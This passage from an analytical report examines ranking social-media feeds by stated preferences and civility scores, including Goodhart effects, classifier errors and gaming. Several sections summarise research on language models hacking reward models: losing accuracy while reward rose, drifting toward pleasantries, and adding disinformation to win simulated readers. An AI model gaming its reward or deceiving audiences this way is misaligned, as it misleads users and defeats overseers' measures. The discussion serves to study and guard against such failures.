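Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied news in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but engaged with both about equally.

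This comparison overstates how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people who had one and excluded four who didn't. The definition was also broad, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post after giving that category one coin or none. Participants had ten coins to divide among eight posts, so someone who wanted all eight kinds equally would give six of them one coin each, and a single like on one of those six could then count as a gap.

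The 20 people in the final sample also chose from 15 posts to arrange a feed for an imaginary young activist, conservative or independent. Their feeds put trustworthy sources at the top and were less similar to a feed ranked by total engagement than random orderings were. They contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, so Kim and colleagues suggest that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

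Milli and colleagues' result is better evidence on that point, because their participants judged tweets for themselves. In the other study, the researchers deliberately included both parties' views among the 15 posts, and participants chose for an imaginary reader. People may choose what they think would be good for such a reader, even if they wouldn't choose it for themselves.

A longer trial could show whether people still like the feed they asked for after using it for a while. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes one, in which university researchers worked with Meta to make Facebook's ranking respond to users' feedback over several months. Only people who choose to take part get the new ranking, and they may care more than most about what is in their feeds.

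### When the answers mislead the ranker

When asked what they value, people sometimes give the answer that makes them look good. Someone may praise a long report on water policy, then scroll past the next five. If the ranker learns only from the praise, it will fill the feed with posts the user admires but never reads, so it also needs to give some weight to behaviour.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Participants at the industry workshop said it was hard to get people to answer anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which makes good posts hard to tell from acceptable ones. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms also get different answers depending on whether they ask if a post makes the user angry or if it would make people angry. The second question lets users admit to a reaction without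 saying it is their own.

But a wish to look fair-minded probably doesn't explain the Twitter results, because participants kept attacks on their opponents.

A random survey avoids one problem with engagement and user controls, that a small number of people supply most of the data. It is also harder to game, because campaigners can't choose to receive the question, whereas anyone can report an opponent's posts. But people still choose whether to answer. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 users whether they want more political arguments:

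| Group | Asked | Answered | Want more, among those who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual users | 800 | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Political enthusiasts | 200 | 60 | 45 (75%) |

Of the 100 people who answered, 55% want more politics. If each group's answers are typical of the group, the true figure is 35%. The platform can correct this by giving casual users' answers more weight, much as Meta does. But weighting corrects only for differences that the platform has data on. If the casual users who dislike politics most close the survey without answering, the corrected figure will still be too high.

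Even if every user answered honestly, their answers would leave out harm to other people. The "bad for the world" question is meant to capture this harm, and people do notice some of it. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports that in an American survey that ended in February 2024, one in three adults said they had seen content on social media or messaging services that was bad for the world. Asked about its effects, they mentioned misleading people, stirring up hatred between groups and making violence more likely.

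However, readers can report only the harm they recognise. Suppose someone posts a false rumour that a local shopkeeper sells stolen goods. Ten thousand people read it, and the platform asks ten of them whether it was worth their time. All ten say yes, because they believe it and are glad to know. If asked whether the post was good for the world, they might well say yes again, since it seems to warn their neighbours. The shopkeeper would disagree, but the platform is unlikely to survey him.

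## What happens when a civility score is itself optimised

Most experiments with civility scores have made moderate changes to an existing feed. A platform could instead make the score its ranker's main objective, but this can fail even if the score is accurate.

This example reuses the earlier puppy and cycling posts, with their engagement scores at a reply weight of 5, and adds a greeting that says only "Have a wonderful day, everyone!" A classifier rates each post's civility from 0 to 1. The ranker multiplies the rating by a weight and adds the result to the engagement score.

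| Post | Engagement score | Civility | Total at weight 0.2 | Total at weight 1 | Total at weight 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclists | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Puppy | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 2.82 |
| Greeting | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 3.10 |

A civility weight of 0.2 is too small to change the order. Between 0.36 and 1.6, the puppy post ranks first, above the argument about cycling, which is probably what the platform wanted. At 3, the greeting ranks first, although civility is its only merit. All the ratings may still be correct, since the greeting is perfectly civil.

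### Why the highest scores disappoint

Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter more the harder a platform selects on the score. Suppose every post has a true civility, C, and the classifier reports

S = C + E,

where E is its error. Measure C and E from their averages, so that both average 0. Assume that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the error is independent of the true civility. How civil should one expect a post with a score of 3 to be?

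If C and E have the same variance, the standard measure of spread, then on average each supplies half of the score, because nothing distinguishes one from the other. The expected civility is 1.5. If the error has four times as much variance, one can treat it as the sum of four independent errors, each with the same variance as C. The score then has five interchangeable parts that supply a fifth each, so the expected civility is only 0.6. For any two variances,

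expected civility at score s = s × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(E)).

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences in civility. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula to describe one form of Goodhart's law in language model training.

The classifier's errors are as likely to be negative as positive across all posts, but many of the posts it ranks highest are overrated. Suppose civility and classifier error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a post's score is their sum. The higher-scoring half of posts then has an average score of 1.13 but an average civility of 0.56, so the scores overstate the benefit of a mild re-ranking by about 0.56. About one post in 60 scores 3 or more, and a score of 3 overstates a post's civility by 1.5 on average.

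Under these assumptions, selecting more strongly for high scores never makes the feed less civil, because a post scoring 3 is still likely to be more civil than one scoring 2. The feed becomes more civil than it was, but by less than the increase in scores would suggest.

### When a few errors are very large

That reassurance depends on errors following a bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common, because their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when only options scoring above a rising threshold are kept, assuming that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the remaining options eventually falls back to the average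 across all options. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options rises without limit.

As a simplified example of the first pattern, suppose a platform has a million posts whose true civility follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The classifier scores 999 of every 1,000 posts correctly and scores the other one 10 points too high.

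| Posts kept | Correctly scored | Misread | Average true civility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above 1 | 158,500 | 1,000 | 1.52 |
| Score above 2 | 22,700 | 1,000 | 2.27 |
| Score above 3 | 1,350 | 1,000 | 1.89 |
| Score above 4 | 32 | 1,000 | 0.13 |

Average civility peaks at a threshold of about 2.45, where only about one in eight of the posts kept is misread. Raising the threshold further removes many civil posts but almost no misread ones. A test that kept every post scoring above 2 would look successful, but its results would not show what happens above 4.

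A cap on the score prevents the collapse. If every score above 2 counts as 2, misread and civil posts at the cap tie, so the misread ones no longer rank higher. Posts chosen at random from those at the cap have an average civility of 2.27. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome. Perspective's scores already have an upper limit of 1, but just below that limit a misread post can still rank above a civil one.

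Kwa and colleagues tested two models that score language model output, and most of the scores looked light-tailed. They didn't test civility classifiers, so a platform would have to examine the errors in its own scores, especially the largest errors.

### What the score leaves out

Even an error-free civility score covers only part of what people want from a feed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when maximising such a partial target does harm. One of its examples is a feed whose value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100.

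Suppose the platform maximises only revenue and engagement quality, and that no attribute can fall below zero. The starting numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Sum of the two targets | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

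At first, it is worth trading some diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement quality, because the feed has plenty of diversity and well-being but little of the other two. Later, the platform gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for small gains in revenue and engagement quality, which the feed already has, yet the platform's target keeps rising.

The general theorem says that complete optimisation of a partial target can push total value below any level one cares to name. It needs several assumptions:

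- Value rises with every attribute, and the target leaves out at least one of them.
- Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The system keeps going until it has raised the target as far as possible.

Feeds fit the second assumption well, because a post at the top pushes another one down. The fourth assumption is more doubtful, because the loss of news stops once a feed contains none, though a loss of trust or friendship might go much further. The experiment in which people became lonelier when toxic posts disappeared suggests that loneliness is one attribute a civility score omits.

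The example also shows why replacing one target with another may achieve little. If the platform maximises a single attribute, whichever it chooses, that attribute reaches 10, the other three fall to zero and the total is 10. Targeting three attributes raises the total to 17.3. The single-attribute totals are equal partly because the example values all four attributes equally, and a real platform might well prefer a civil but dull feed to an angry one. But ranking only for civility neglects the other attributes in much the same way as ranking only for engagement.

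Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model. The first holds the omitted attributes constant while raising the target. The second moves in small steps and chooses a new target after each. A short enough step increases value if the target contains the attributes that currently give people the most value per unit of resource, and if the system doesn't waste resources. This is a mathematical argument for mild re-ranking, as long as the platform checks what people are missing before it takes another step.

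### Reward models that helped and then harmed

The best measurements of over-optimisation come from work on language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its comparisons. They then selected answers by a small model's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

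In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original mix, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how fast improvement turns into damage. R peaks when d is α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. For this method, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n.

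With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gain of 0.76. The gain peaks at 0.83 with about 43 answers, then falls to 0.66 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 60,000. A feed ranker similarly picks the best of several hundred posts, but nobody has measured α and β for a civility score. In the experiments, larger reward models and more data generally delayed the decline in gain.

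The regression formula can't produce a peak like this, because it always predicts some further gain. Gao and colleagues attribute the peak mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may give high scores to answers so long that nobody wants them. Similarly, a civility classifier trained on ordinary comments may misjudge posts that use ten polite phrases in a row.

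*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar problems in methods that have no separate reward model. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions while its measured reward rose. Its answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were on average 86 words longer.

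Over-optimisation doesn't always take the same course. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites research by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The effect of a classifier's errors depends on which posts they favour. A classifier that scores every post 0.2 too high does no harm, because it leaves the order unchanged.

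More feedback helps, but less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons people have supplied and K is a limit on how far optimisation may go. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and therefore raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%. Beyond that point, a platform that raises K is mostly optimising errors. Retraining on fresh feedback slows the decline too, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

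These studies leave out deliberate manipulation, which certainly happens in feeds. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, but people who post for a living study the ranking and change what they write in response.

### How posters might please a classifier

People can still attack opponents under a civility ranker. For example, "I'm genuinely curious how people who vote that way manage to dress themselves" is an insult phrased as a question, with no swear words. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) documents harm of this kind in the replies of a Chinese chatbot called Robert. Perspective gave the replies low average scores for toxicity and insult, but when the researchers read them, they found some that used jokes and slang to echo or endorse what users had written about despair and self-harm.

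Some users may post comments with little content, such as "So important, thank you for sharing", because they are safe under almost any post. Language models have already drifted towards this kind of text when developers rewarded pleasantness. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation. Under the strongest training, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally been trained to favour apologies, after which the language model produced apologies so persistently that training collapsed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of needlessly cautious and wordy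 answers.

A campaigner can also easily use a language model to write a hundred versions of the same attack, then post the one with the best civility score. The regression formula shows why this is worse than ordinary selection. The versions share the same hostile message, so their true civility varies little, while the classifier's errors may vary as much as they do across ordinary posts. If the variance of true civility is 0.1 and that of the errors is 1, a version that scores 3 points above the average version is likely to be only 0.27 points more civil. The same classifier could be fairly reliable across a normal day's posts, where true civility varies more.

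Posters wouldn't all have to discover these methods for themselves. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reviews contests in which people write documents to rank highly in a search engine, and reports that losers tend to copy the winners. *RLRF* (2025) uses a ranker's decisions to train language models to write higher-ranking documents.

Some people would presumably respond honestly to the score, writing more politely because politeness brought more readers, which is the result the platform wants. Immorlica and colleagues' model of competing creators suggests that the outcome depends on how much less effort the tricks take than real civility. Adding a courteous opening takes a few seconds, far less time than understanding an opponent.

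### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn to win over an audience. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: selling products, campaigning for candidates and writing social media posts about news articles. In each round a model wrote two messages, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the readers' stated reasons.

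After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, even though the instructions explicitly told the models to stay truthful. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post said 80.

The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation is a relative increase, equivalent to about three extra false posts in a hundred. But on the same task, Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became more popular. The pattern also weakened when El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. Populist campaign language and misleading sales claims still increased, but the average change in election disinformation was zero, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became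 slightly less common.

Only one test of the training's success used real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. Nobody tested the social media posts on real readers, who might notice invented facts and stop trusting the author. So the experiments show that training for popularity can make posts less truthful, but not that it usually does.

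They also rewarded popularity with readers, not civility. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model to write posts for a civility classifier and then asked people how civil the posts were. The nearest evidence comes from *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which reworded comments that used "you" and had two Claude models label them for toxicity. After the rewording, one model caught 60.7% of the truly toxic comments, down from 65.0%, and the other caught 71.0%, down from 74.6%. These drops are small, but they came from one simple edit, with no search for wording that would fool the models.

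*CHASE* (2026) repeatedly optimised documents for rank rather than civility. One language model ranked the documents, a second rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Across six subjects, the features that the ranking rewarded gradually became a poorer guide to quality, even though the ranker never changed. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings with rules and found that models in training learned strategies that obeyed the rules while defeating their purpose. Similarly, a polite post calling for a minority to lose the vote would satisfy a civility rule while defeating its purpose.

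### Posters had no reason to adapt

The field experiments on re-ranking can't show how people who post would respond to civility ranking, because the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X changed only a few thousand people's feeds. A politician with 100,000 followers might have had two or three participants among them. If the software moved her insults down in those feeds, everyone else's feed still rewarded them, so she lost almost no readers and probably never noticed.

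The experiments therefore measured how readers respond to a different selection of existing posts. They didn't test whether publishers and parties would become less hostile if the ranking stopped rewarding hostility. They also didn't test whether people would game the score, because nobody had a reason to game a score that affected so few readers. People who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it, but that doesn't answer either question, because the ranking of their own posts in other people's feeds hadn't changed.

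*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. The filter did not change how users behaved, which is some evidence against expecting a quick improvement in manners. But a filter doesn't bring unusually civil posts more readers, as a civility ranking would, so it gives users less incentive to improve or to cheat.

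A proper test would apply the new ranking to everyone in some towns or language communities, tell posters there about it, and keep the old ranking in similar communities. It would probably need to run for a year or more, because publishers and political parties take time to learn what a new ranking rewards.

### Target, weighted term, guardrail or audit

A platform can use the same civility score in four ways, which differ mainly in how much anyone gains by raising it.

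| Use | What it protects against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sole target | Hostility that the classifier recognises | Loses whatever the score omits, and rewards gaming most |
| Weighted term with a cap | A ranking that ignores civility, or one in which a faulty score decides everything | Very engaging hostile posts can still win |
| Guardrail metric | Changes that make the feed less civil than an agreed limit | Gives no reason to do better than the limit |
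| Independent audit | A widening gap between the score and people's experience | Takes time and money, and changes nothing by itself |

A civility score is hardest to defend as the sole ranking target, because ranking then favours the posts with the most extreme scores, where errors do the most damage. This use might suit a small forum whose members want calm above all else and whose moderators read everything.

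A weighted term lets other qualities compete with civility. In the opening example, a weight of 1 means that no post can gain more than 1 point from its civility rating, even if its author games the classifier. Capping the rating at 0.8 as well would stop the greeting from gaining on the puppy by becoming even blander. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimisation among the established ways to reduce the harm from a flawed objective. But a cap also limits the good the term can do. If predicted replies add 5 points to a quarrel, a civility term worth at most 1 can't move it below a friendly post that gets few replies, so the platform would have to limit the engagement terms too.

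A guardrail makes civility a condition the ranking must meet, rather than a term added to the ranking score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests this approach for the chatbot that kept saying goodbye, maximising "love" reactions only among answers that remain highly helpful. A feed might similarly maximise users' stated preferences while giving no more than 5% of views to posts with a toxicity score above 0.7. Authors then gain nothing by lowering a post's score from 0.3 to 0.1, so they have less reason to write blandly. But a score just under 0.7 also counts the same as a low one, so if the main target is still engagement, the ranker will favour provocative posts that just pass.

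Guardrails can also fail gradually. If engineers test 100 changes that each make the feed slightly less civil, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the harm, about 20 changes will pass, and their effects may add up. A platform therefore needs to compare today's feed with the feed from a year ago as well as last week's. It also has to choose what to protect, because a guardrail can also protect engagement, as Facebook's limit on lost sessions did. A platform that made civility its target would need guardrails for what the score omits, such as news and posts from friends.

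Audits measure what the other uses have achieved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard advice for language models, which is to check a high reward-model score against human judgements that were not used in training. For a feed, auditors could show people a random sample of posts as users saw them, with the surrounding conversation, and ask them how hostile each post was. If about 10% of views go to hostile posts, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes roughly 3,500 random views. Rerunning the platform's own classifier would be cheaper but would repeat its mistakes.

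In *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, a presentation for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of technology workers, Shiffman asks platforms to release thousands or tens of thousands of randomly sampled public views every day or week. She also wants to know how many people see harmful content repeatedly. She argues for outside data partly because a company's main metrics influence its employees as well as its users. If a company rewards staff for engagement, a team that reduces harm also has to stop colleagues from accidentally undoing its work.

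Finding out whether people are lonelier, better informed or warmer towards their opponents requires outcome surveys, not ratings of posts, and the survey answers have to stay out of the ranker's training data. Robertson, del Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media may reduce online proxy failure*, propose giving users' expressed preferences more weight in ranking. That may well improve feeds, but once a ranker is trained to improve the answers to a question, better answers are no longer independent evidence. A platform could train on one set of questions and leave another set, and the choice of whom to ask, to outside researchers.

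Such surveys are expensive because the effects are small. Even the Challenge was too small to detect differences between its five rankers. A company could survey far more people cheaply inside its own app, but it would control the questions and the data, and could decide not to publish the answers.
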